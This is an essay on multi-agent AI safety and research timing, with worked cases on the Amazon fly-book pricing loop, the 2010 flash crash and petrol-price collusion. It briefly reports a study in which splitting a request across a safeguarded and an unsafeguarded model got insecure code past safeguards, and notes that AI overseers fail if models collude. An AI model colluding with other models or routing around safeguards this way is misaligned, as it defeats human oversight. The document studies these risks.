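# Failures between interacting algorithms and AI agents, and whether they show that safety work cannot wait

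## The case for waiting, and what past failures could say about it

Multi-agent safety is the branch of AI safety research that deals with harm caused by interactions between automated systems, rather than by any one system. The subject is older than modern AI. Programs that trade shares, software that sets petrol prices, and AI agents (language models that have tools and a goal, and take many steps without a person approving each one) all react to other programs that their owners often know little about. Even when each program works as designed, they can do damage together.

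The dispute is mostly about timing. Some people think research and rules on interacting AI systems can wait until such systems are common, something goes wrong, or better tools exist. Others think waiting will leave too little time, and they point to past failures such as the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The dates of such failures can in principle help settle the dispute, provided one uses the right dates.

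### What counts as an interaction failure

An interaction failure is harm that arises from how two or more automated systems respond to each other, and that none of them would have caused alone. The second condition excludes many cases, including the loss at the American trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. Knight installed its order-routing software incorrectly, and the software flooded the market with unintended orders, losing the firm more than $400 million in under an hour. Other firms' programs traded against those orders, but the fault was in Knight's system alone, and the firm would still have lost money if every counterparty had been a person.

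A workable test is to imagine replacing one of the systems with something that does not react. If the harm would still have happened, a single system was at fault; otherwise, the reaction produced it. Real events can have both causes, and then one has to ask how much of the harm would have remained.

Attacks that people direct do not count as interaction failures either. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a user who wants insecure code splits the job between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. The pair produced such code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for each model alone, but the user supplied the plan and the intention. The survey classifies such cases as multi-agent security, so it covers more than interaction failure in the sense used here.

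The harm from these failures may fall on people other than the systems' owners. In tacit collusion, prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between sellers. When sellers' programs produce this result, the sellers benefit and their customers pay the higher prices.

### Three ways of putting the work off

The case for deferring research and rules on interacting AI systems depends on what people would wait for. They could wait until companies have deployed interacting agents widely, until a first small failure occurs, or until AI systems can do the research themselves.

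The reason for waiting until systems are widely deployed is that people misjudge distant problems. Toby Ord (2014) made this point about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He imagines someone who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safe. She may later learn that AI was not the main danger, that she had picked the wrong part of AI, that policy work would have done more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness with respect to time and thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

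Ord made that estimate when he thought the danger was decades away. He cites a survey of 174 experts whose median guess for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Researchers don't need to look 25 years ahead to study interacting agents now. By August 2026, William Anderson was writing about failures that had already happened, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The discount for nearsightedness should therefore be smaller for work on agents like those, though it may still be large for work on systems that nobody has built.

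Another reason to wait is that single systems may have to come first. Alignment, the problem of making one AI system act as the person it works for wants, remains unsolved, and a setting with several systems is harder still. Hammond and colleagues cite this, along with the rarity of multi-agent systems, to explain why so few people have studied interaction risks. They do not use it to justify waiting, but it would support the argument that it makes little sense to study how agents behave together if nobody can yet control how one behaves alone, and that progress on the single agent may also solve some of the joint problems without separate work.

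Another reason to wait for a first small failure is that a real failure would show which mechanism matters and give regulators and companies firmer evidence to act on than a scenario. Ord makes the general point that people can tailor their efforts to a threat when they see it up close. But waiting works only if small failures come before large ones, someone recognises them for what they are, and there is enough time between the small failure and the large one to build a remedy.

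The argument for waiting until AI can do the research starts from another item on Ord's list, that early work may be wasteful because people could have done it more easily with tools built later. He does not name AI as one of those tools, but it is a natural addition. If an AI research system can do in a week what now takes a team a year, then a year of the team's work today saves the system a week later.

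Waiting for AI systems to help with this research raises a problem that most other research topics don't have. Hammond and colleagues note that many proposals for making advanced AI safe use one model to oversee or challenge another, and that these proposals fail if the models collude. A population of AI researchers, with other AI systems checking their results, would be a multi-agent system of that kind. So at least the research on whether AI workers and AI checkers can be trusted to stay independent seems to have to come before the help arrives, though the rest of the field might be able to wait.

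### Reasons to start early

Ord also names four considerations that favour acting early. Work that corrects the course of a whole field is worth more the earlier it comes, because all later work follows the better course. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if people invest in them sooner. Work that attracts more workers or money can multiply, and Ord suggests that an early hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred later ones. Finally, some research has what he calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to finish before the next begins, so adding people at the end does not help. He is least sure of this last consideration, and remarks that the examples he knows from business span a couple of years at most.

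Ord concludes that setting direction and building capacity should come early, and that most direct research on specific risks should come later. He makes exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is credible or that makes a field respectable enough to attract others. That leaves less room for deferral than the remark about a tenth suggests. A programme to find out how likely and how severe interaction failures are would fall under these exceptions.

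Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) states a firmer preference in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. All else being equal, he favours working earlier and working on the risks that might come early. His reasons are that people are uncertain when they will face a given risk, that extra work brings diminishing returns, and that more people will probably work on these risks in future.

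A toy calculation, which is not one of his, shows how the three fit together. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a danger arrives in year 5, by when the field will have done 100 units of work, and nine chances in ten that it arrives in year 20, after 10,000 units. Suppose also that the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of the total, so that one further unit is worth 1 divided by that total. A unit done in year 1 counts whenever the danger comes, and its expected value is

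0.1/100 + 0.9/10,000 = 0.00109.

A unit done in year 10 counts only if the danger comes late, and is worth 0.9/10,000, or 0.00009. The early unit is worth about twelve times as much, and nearly all of the difference comes from the unlikely case where the danger arrives early, when little other work would exist. Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning to suggest that people may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon. He considered those scenarios relatively unlikely, but argued that there will be no time to address them later.

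If Ord's discount makes early research worth only a tenth as much, because it so easily misses its target, the value of the early unit falls to 0.000109, barely above the late one. The numbers are invented and the near tie is an accident, but the trade-off is real. Cotton-Barratt's preference holds "all else being equal", and early research may suffer more from nearsightedness. Whether early or late work is worth more depends on how badly people would misjudge the problem today, which no general argument can establish.

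Later modelling has tended to favour doing more safety work now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* finds that spending strategies that do well across a wide variety of possible worlds also support a higher rate of spending. That result concerns safety work on artificial general intelligence as a whole, so it does not settle how to divide the money between work on single systems and work on groups of them.

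### The claim that the work is urgent

Hammond and colleagues argue against deferring safety work on interacting systems. They describe multi-agent risks as "systematically underappreciated and understudied", and they write that, at the current rate of progress and adoption, "we therefore urgently need to evaluate (and prepare to mitigate)" them. Evaluation and preparation are close to the kinds of work that Ord would also schedule early, so the two positions are closer than the word "urgently" implies. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to start building remedies.

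The description "understudied" has some support. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, sorted the companies' safety papers by topic and found none that fitted best under multi-agent safety. The review adds that this count understates the companies' interest, because Google DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent work, and senior figures from it and Anthropic sit on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, the non-profit that published the survey by Hammond and colleagues. The 2024 count also doesn't cover what the companies have done since.

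Hammond and colleagues argue that safety work on single agents will not necessarily address the risks between them, which counts against the view that single systems must come first. They include only risks that could not arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. Agents that faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict, because the people's interests differ. Errors small enough to tolerate in one system can compound across many.

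In one of their own experiments, they trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. In 40 simulations the pair failed to clear a path 31 times; two models without the special training failed twice. Each specialised model had learned a convention that works well in its own country. The experimenters built the clash into the design, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often such clashes would occur on real roads, but the result does show that models can fail together even when each is competent on its own.

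The survey also draws on past failures. Its discussion of destabilising dynamics includes the 2010 crash as one of the best-known examples of a feedback loop between automated traders. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies did not find that high-frequency trading programs caused the crash, though the programs contributed to it. They use the case to argue that more fast-moving agents may bring more instability, because competition pushes firms towards traders that act much faster than the people overseeing them, who then struggle to react when something goes wrong. They also cite that day's trading halt as a model for rules that would force a pause between AI systems.

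They use pricing software to make a different point. Under the heading of collusion, they cite a study of German petrol stations whose results, they say, "strongly suggest" that the pricing algorithms adapted so as to collude. They add that most such algorithms are crude compared with current AI systems, and that the potential profit will attract more advanced ones. If simple programs can already learn to keep prices high, more capable ones presumably can too.

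Both cases show that a mechanism is real and that simple programs are enough to produce it, which answers anyone who thinks interaction failures are speculative. The urgency comes from the forecast that large numbers of advanced agents will soon deal with each other. In a February 2025 summary titled *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that most of the dynamics in question "have not yet emerged" but still calls for urgent work. Those positions are consistent, but a crash that took minutes does not by itself show how many months or years of warning the next kind of system will give.

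### Five measures of time

To get that information out of a past case, one has to keep five lengths of time apart.

- The deployment-to-harm gap runs from the date when a kind of system comes into real use to the first serious harm from its interactions.
- Event speed is the time from the start of a harmful episode to its worst point. A fast event has a small value.
- Detection delay runs from the start of an episode until someone able to act recognises it for what it is.
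- Response delay runs from that recognition until the episode stops.
- Lead time is how long people need to research, build and put in place a safeguard that works.

Safety work helps in time only if it starts early enough to be ready by the first serious harm. Waiting for deployment therefore succeeds only if the deployment-to-harm gap, the time from first real use to the first serious harm, is at least as long as the work's lead time. If the work waits for wide deployment, and that arrives years after first real use, those years are subtracted from the time available before the first serious harm.

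Waiting for a small failure at date F adds the delay d before anyone recognises it, so the condition becomes F + d + L ≤ H. Each month of that delay leaves one month less to build the remedy. Waiting for AI researchers, who become available at date A and cut the lead time to L′, requires A + L′ ≤ H. However short L′ is, this wait fails if the harm comes before A.

None of these conditions depends on how fast an event unfolds. If an event reaches its worst point before people can detect it and respond, only an automatic safeguard will help, such as a circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity when it crosses a set limit. That is a strong reason to have the safeguard in place before the event, but it doesn't suggest that the event will come soon. A market could run on automated traders for twenty years and then collapse in ten minutes, which would have left ample time to wait, study the traders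 and install the breaker. A slow harm can also begin in the first week of use.

Lead time is the hardest of these to estimate, because it includes any research still needed, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. Hammond and colleagues report that, by early 2025, methods by which agents learn to reward each other for cooperating had worked only with fairly simple agents in simple environments and had not really transferred to language-model agents. A forced pause in trading, by contrast, needs no new research.

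### The book about flies

A small case from April 2011 shows how the measures work. It also shows an interaction failure in full, because the mechanism fits in two lines of arithmetic. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but two shops, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy for well over a million dollars.

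Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the rules. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made its copy the cheapest new one by a hair. Some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook did not own the book, and wanted a margin over what it would have to pay profnath if an order came in. Either rule makes sense against a price that stays put: profnath would settle just below it, bordeebook about 27% above. Against each other, one full round multiplies bordeebook's price by

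0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429.

The price therefore grows by 26.8% a round and doubles in just under three rounds. As Eisen points out, any pair of factors whose product exceeds 1 will make the prices grow exponentially. If bordeebook's markup had been smaller than 0.17%, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen.

The recorded prices allow a check. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a blog post, gives both opening figures, $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, and January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), relaying CNN, says that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. Starting from the higher opening price:

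| When | Rounds | Computed price | Recorded price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look, about 8 April | 0 | (start) | $2,198,177.95 |
| The next day | 1 | $2,788,233 | "nearly $2.8 million" |
| End of the next day | 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| Peak, 18 April | 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

Ten rounds in ten days reproduce the $23.7 million price to within about $40, and rounding in the second factor could explain the difference. No seller intervened in that time, and no outside event is needed to explain the price.

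The deployment-to-harm gap cannot be measured here, because Eisen does not say when either shop began using its software and there was hardly any harm. Hammond and colleagues mention the episode in a footnote as amusing and fortunately harmless. Event speed is at least the ten days that Eisen watched. The true figure must be longer, since the price was already around two million dollars when he began watching. If bordeebook had started near $135, the price to which it later returned, it would have taken 41 rounds to reach the price Eisen first saw. At one round a day, the climb would have begun in late February and lasted about seven weeks in all.

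The definition of detection delay includes the words "someone able to act" because the person who notices a failure may not be able to stop it. Eisen had a good idea of what was going on by the end of his second day, but he ran neither shop. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Someone who could change the price had noticed, after roughly the whole seven weeks. The exact time they noticed is unknown, so the response delay cannot be separated from the detection delay, although changing a price by hand takes minutes.

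A remedy would also have taken little time to develop. Eisen observes that neither algorithm had a check on the prices it produced, and a ceiling is about the simplest safeguard a programmer can write. It is doubtful that either shop added one. Kent Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price was climbing again four days after the reset, reaching $237.19 on 23 April. One of the shops may have changed its rule, since the old factors, applied to $134.97, would have given $217.15 and then $275.44.

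## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). No news that day explains the fall and recovery. Nearly $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016), where two of the paper's three authors worked.

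### Futures, market makers and high-frequency traders

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Investors use futures on a share index to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. The contract at the centre of the crash was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500, which is an index of 500 large American companies. One E-mini is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day. It trades only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Investors who fear a fall can sell E-minis instead of selling their shares, and if the market drops, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares.

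Buyers and sellers rarely turn up at the same moment. Market makers fill the gap by buying contracts from whoever is in a hurry to sell and reselling them soon after for slightly more. They try to end the day owning almost nothing. High-frequency traders also buy and sell all day and hold little, but they use very fast programs and trade far more often. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every E-mini trade by account and classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash, those 16 accounts did about a third of the trading. The E-mini market, unlike the share markets, imposed no duties on market makers, so these traders were free to stop buying when prices fell.

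### The afternoon by the clock

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares. Times below are in New York time.

Prices had been falling since the morning because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* names the seller as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas, and calls the order large but basically unremarkable for a firm that had made similar trades for decades. But the regulators said it was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. The firm used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

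High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and some longer-term buyers bought the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, firms that profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and sold shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds the companies in the S&P 500 and trades like a single share. Each of those trades moved some of the selling from futures to the stock market.

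The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, so they had little room for the rest of the fund's 75,000-contract order. They bought in the first minutes but sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the low, competing with the fund's program for the few buyers left. They also traded heavily with one another, a pattern traders call the hot-potato effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but the regulators found that they had added only about 200 to their holdings.

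By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. At that second an automatic safeguard at the CME, the Stop Logic Functionality, suspended E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the fund's program kept selling during the recovery and finished at around 2:51.

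Some shares kept falling after futures prices had started to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell at any price once a share drops to a chosen level. These orders now reached a market with hardly any buyers, where they were matched with stub quotes. Stub quotes were offers to buy for as little as a cent, which dealers posted to satisfy a rule that they must always quote a price and never expected anyone to accept. The minutes of a meeting on 24 May (CFTC and SEC, 2010) describe one unnamed stock whose bids fell to almost nothing within five seconds and seem to have stayed there for ten seconds or more, while trades went through at those prices.

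Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, while ETFs made up about 70% of those that fell by 60% or more. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its starting price.

### How the volume rule fed on itself

Selling 9% of recent volume is usually cautious, but the rule relies on volume as a sign that plenty of people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the volume came from intermediaries reselling what they had just bought.

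A small example shows the effect. Suppose other people trade 6,000 E-minis a minute, roughly the average rate on the three days before the crash. Suppose also that each contract the program sells changes hands k times before it reaches someone who keeps it. If V is the total volume in a minute, then

V this minute = 6,000 + k × 0.09 × V last minute.

With k = 1, each contract goes straight to a lasting buyer. With k = 10, it passes through nine intermediaries first.

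| Minute | Contracts the program sells, k = 1 | Contracts the program sells, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 540 |
| 2 | 589 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 593 | 1,463 |
| 4 | 593 | 1,857 |
| 5 | 593 | 2,211 |

In the first case, the program settles at 593 contracts a minute and finishes in just over two hours. In the second, it is selling four times as fast by the fifth minute, although nobody outside the chain has started trading more. After 13 minutes, it would have sold about 34,000 contracts.

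The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in roughly that time, but the match is partly luck. Volume on 6 May was more than double the average of the previous days, and some of that was unrelated to this order. With a starting volume of 12,000 contracts a minute, a k of about seven gives nearly the same total. The example also leaves out the falling price, which led other people to sell more.

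Volume in the example approaches a limit of 6,000/(1 − 0.09k). Once k passes 11, 0.09k exceeds 1 and there is no limit, as with the booksellers' prices.

*High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kyle, describes the same loop, in which hot-potato trading raised the volume, the higher volume sped up the sale, and the faster sale probably pushed the price down further. According to the regulators, the sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same firm had taken more than five hours. For the earlier sale, the firm had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

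### The dispute over causes

Researchers agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree about which part to call the cause. Their answer affects whether the crash counts as an interaction failure.

According to the official account, the large sale set off the fall and other traders' responses deepened it. The replacement test swaps the fund's program for one that sells 500 contracts a minute whatever happens. The sale would then last two and a half hours and the volume loop would disappear, which suggests that the reaction between programs did much of the harm. The fund's program would also have done far less damage in a market where most of the volume came from buyers who meant to keep their contracts. A critic could still argue that a program with no price limit is a bad program and that the firm that used it was at fault. Nanex, a market data company, disputes the seller's role,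 arguing that the seller's orders always waited for buyers and never took prices already on offer. But other researchers found that half of the sell orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best price available.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that, in the minutes of the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so the imbalance was several times larger than what these intermediaries were willing to hold. Arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the difference. Kyle concludes that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it.

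Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the fast programs behaved abnormally that afternoon. They related second-by-second changes in the high-frequency traders' holdings to changes in price over the three earlier days, then checked whether the relation shifted during the fall. It barely shifted for these traders, but it shifted clearly for the slower market makers. The fast programs therefore seem to have behaved as usual in the crash, which included trading just ahead of price changes. On the earlier days they made 58% of the purchases that used up the last contracts on offer before a price rise, but only 15% of the purchases just after it.

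That finding fits the idea that systems can each work as built and still do harm together. But Kirilenko and colleagues say their method shows how holdings and prices moved together and doesn't establish which drove the other. The official report also relied in part on an early version of their analysis, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite economic models in which a sudden large sale can crash a market without any fast programs, because the intermediaries have limited capacity. Some of the fall would probably have happened even if people had been trading in place of the programs.

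*Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulates a market with slow and fast traders, and defines a flash crash as a drop of at least 5% that reverses within 30 minutes. Such crashes occurred repeatedly when both kinds of trader were present, and never when the modellers removed the fast ones. The simulation applies the replacement test directly. But the modellers wrote the traders' rules, so the result may not hold for the real market, and nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the trading programs to check.

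In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his house near Heathrow airport, and American authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing. A spoofer places large orders that he means to cancel, so that other traders expect heavy selling and lower their prices. *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015) puts his alleged profits at $40 million. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish what part he played in the crash.

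Aldrich and his co-authors studied the day's trading by the millisecond, and Fortune (2016) reports their claim to have been the first to do so. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Navinder Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, even if the orders were illegal. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* quotes their explanation, which is close to the official one. They attribute the crash to fragile market conditions and a large sell order executed in a particularly disruptive way.

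If the American authorities were right, the crash was only partly an interaction failure, since a person directed the deception. Interaction would still have played a part, because false orders move prices only when other traders react to them, and many of those traders were programs.

Another possible explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down. American shares trade on many exchanges, and the E-mini trades on yet another. Arbitrageurs normally link these markets, so someone selling futures in Chicago can indirectly reach people buying shares in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, find evidence they call suggestive that this link failed, leaving the fund's program to sell only to buyers on one exchange, at a high cost to the fund. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a summary for general readers in INSEAD Knowledge, one of the two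 argues that a breakdown in arbitrage comes early enough to serve as a warning.

Theorists have proposed a related mechanism, which *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists among the rival explanations. Dealers in one security learn from the prices of others. When one security's price becomes less informative, dealers in other securities trade less readily, which makes their own prices less informative to everyone else. This explanation and Menkveld and Yueshen's fit the definition of an interaction failure better than the others because neither requires any single trader or exchange to have done anything wrong.

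The explanations are more compatible than they appear, because they cover different parts of the afternoon. A large sale explains why the fall began when it did. The volume rule and hot-potato trading help explain its speed, arbitrage spread it to shares, and stop-loss orders meeting stub quotes produced the trades at a cent. A sale of $4.1 billion in twenty minutes would have lowered prices in almost any market, so interaction between algorithms doesn't explain part of the fall. It does mostly explain the fall's depth and its spread to companies unrelated to the order.

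### The halt that worked and the older one that did not

An automatic safeguard that the CME had installed before the crash stopped the fall in futures. It pauses trading when the next trade would set off a chain of stop orders that could move the price outside a permitted range, which was six index points either way for the E-mini. During the pause, people and programs can still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each day. On 6 May the pause gave buyers a chance to return. A human supervisor could hardly have understood the situation and called a halt in the seconds available.

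The timing supports the idea that the pause caused the recovery but doesn't prove it, since buyers might have arrived at that price anyway. The E-mini began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed, while many shares, which had no comparable halt across the exchanges, kept falling.

American exchanges also had market-wide circuit breakers, adopted after the crash of October 1987, but these did not trigger. By 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which was down about 9% at its lowest. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading at that hour, because the first threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

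Safeguards at individual exchanges may have worsened the crash. When a share's price moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in it to give buyers time to gather. Other exchanges did not slow down, so orders could go to them instead, where there were fewer buyers. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC staffs recorded both this criticism and the opposite view, that the slowdown absorbed some of the selling. Two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for nearly all ETFs, because it was responding slowly, which the rules allowed them to do. It remains unclear how much either step contributed to the crash.

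### The remedies and their dates

On 20 May, two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chairman told Congress that her agency and the exchanges were preparing trading halts for individual shares while the investigation continued. The first trial began in June. If a large company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, all the exchanges would pause trading in it for five minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* also reports a September 2010 trial of clearer rules on which trades exchanges would cancel. In May, the exchanges had cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so a seller who had lost 55% in the fall got nothing back.

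The early halts paused trading only after a bad trade had happened. The limit up-limit down rules, which replaced them, set a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and forbid trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses. The SEC approved the rules in 2012, and the exchanges began to apply them in April 2013. In the same month, the exchanges lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt from 10% to 7%.

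The slowest remedy was a common record of orders. According to the preliminary report, even a few hours of trading were difficult to reconstruct because exchanges and firms kept their data in different formats and there was no fully automated way to collect it. In May 2010 the SEC proposed a rule requiring a consolidated audit trail. It adopted the rule in 2012, but firms did not begin reporting to the new system until 2020.

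| Remedy | First in use | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Halts for single shares | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Clearer rules for cancelling trades | September 2010 | 4 months |
| Ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | 7 months |
| Limit up-limit down bands | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| Consolidated audit trail | June 2020 | 10 years |

The timing of each remedy reflects how much agreement it needed more than how difficult the idea was. A few exchanges could easily write a five-minute pause into their rules, but an audit trail required every exchange and broker to change its systems, and someone had to pay for it.

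### August 2015 and October 2025

On 24 August 2015, after a fall in Chinese shares, the American market opened sharply lower and the Dow dropped more than 1,000 points within minutes. The new bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities, most of them ETFs and similar products.

The rules required the halts, but the halts also caused problems. An ETF normally trades close to the value of its holdings because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Many of those holdings had stopped trading or not yet opened, so arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth and held back. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down about a quarter at its low, when the index had fallen about 5%. Each halt protected the buyers and sellers of one security but removed a price that other traders needed. Applying the lesson of 2010 to the share market one security at a time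 had therefore produced a milder form of the same problem. The exchanges later changed how they reopen securities after a halt.

On Friday 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Many crypto traders borrow heavily to enlarge their bets. When a trader's collateral no longer covers the losses, the exchange's software closes the position. If the trader had bet on a rise, the software sells, which lowers the price, exhausts another trader's collateral and forces another sale. Services that track the exchanges counted about $19 billion of positions closed in this way within a day, the largest total on record.

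As with the E-mini in 2010, software treated the price on one venue as the true value after it had diverged from prices elsewhere. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, a token called USDe, meant to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents while trading much closer to a dollar on other exchanges. Binance used its own market's price to value USDe held as collateral, so some traders lost positions they would have kept if it had used prices from other exchanges. Binance later compensated users.

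No rule paused trading across the crypto exchanges, although by then American share markets had used such halts for 15 years. This is partly because many of the exchanges operate where American and European regulators have little power over them. There are also practical problems, since a halt on one exchange sends sellers to the others, and traders who cannot trade cannot reduce their risk. The tariff news would have lowered prices anyway, so here too the interaction between algorithms explains only the part of the fall beyond what the news would have caused.

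### The five measures for the 2010 crash

The gap between deployment and harm depends on which system one considers. The CME introduced the E-mini in 1997 as a fully electronic contract, 13 years before the crash, but feedback between traders took time to build up. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) estimates that about 30% of E-mini price changes in 1998 were responses to earlier price changes rather than to outside news, and more than 70% from 2007. Counting from 2007, the gap is three years. One could also argue that the first serious harm came in the crash of October 1987, when investment firms followed computerised rules for selling index futures as prices fell, and their selling deepened the losses. Futures on the S&P 500 had then existed for five years. People still carried out many of those trades, so 1987 is at best a partial precedent, but it gave some warning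 of the danger before the E-mini was introduced.

The speed of the crash is easier to establish. Futures reached their low 13 and a half minutes after the sale began, and the steepest part of the fall took less than five minutes. Individual shares could lose nearly all their value in seconds.

Regulators detected the crash within hours but took months to explain it. Their statement that day refers to "unusual trading activity" that had taken place briefly that afternoon (SEC, 2010). The first findings followed on 18 May and the full account on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The charges against Sarao came almost five years after the crash.

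There were smaller warning signs before the crash. The CME's stop logic halted the E-mini several times in the autumn of 2008, and regulators later noted that market data from that period showed conditions like those of 6 May. Researchers have also collected 18,520 "mini flash crashes", very brief jumps or drops in single shares. Many happened before May 2010, but Nanex first identified the pattern only that year. It is uncertain how many of the mini crashes came from programs reacting to each other. The exchanges did not introduce common halts for single shares until after 6 May.

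In futures, the safeguard detected the problem and acted on it with effectively no delay. In shares, nobody stopped the fall, and prices recovered about twenty minutes later, when buyers came back.

The single-share halts, which adapted an idea the futures market already used, had the shortest lead time at five weeks, and the audit trail had the longest at ten years. Only the stop logic, among these safeguards, helped on the day, and the CME had built it before the crash.

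## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Programs that react to each other can also keep prices slightly too high for a long time. Unlike the crash of May 2010, this harm can go almost unnoticed. The best field evidence comes from Germany, where software that sets petrol prices became widely available in 2017.

### Why undercutting pays, and when it stops paying

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. At the price that maximises their joint profit, they each make €500 a day. Either station could cut its price by a fraction of a cent, take nearly all the customers and make almost €1,000. The other would then cut its price too, and if they kept going until the price only covered costs, neither would make a profit.

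If the stations competed for only one day, undercutting would always pay. Because they meet every day, it pays only until the rival responds. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a euro that arrives tomorrow. A low δ can mean that the seller is impatient or that the arrangement may soon end for some other reason. Keeping the high price is worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ).

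If the rival responds the next day, undercutting earns €1,000 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is therefore at least as good when 500/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, or δ ≥ 1/2. This counts as tacit collusion because the stations can keep prices high without talking to each other, as long as each expects a cut to bring retaliation.

If the rival takes k days to respond, the undercutter earns €1,000 a day for k days, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, keeping the price high is worth €5,000, and the value of undercutting depends on the delay:

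| Days before the rival responds | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 |
| 3 | €2,710 |
| 6 | €4,686 |
| 7 | €5,217 |
| 10 | €6,513 |

Undercutting pays only if the rival takes a week or more.

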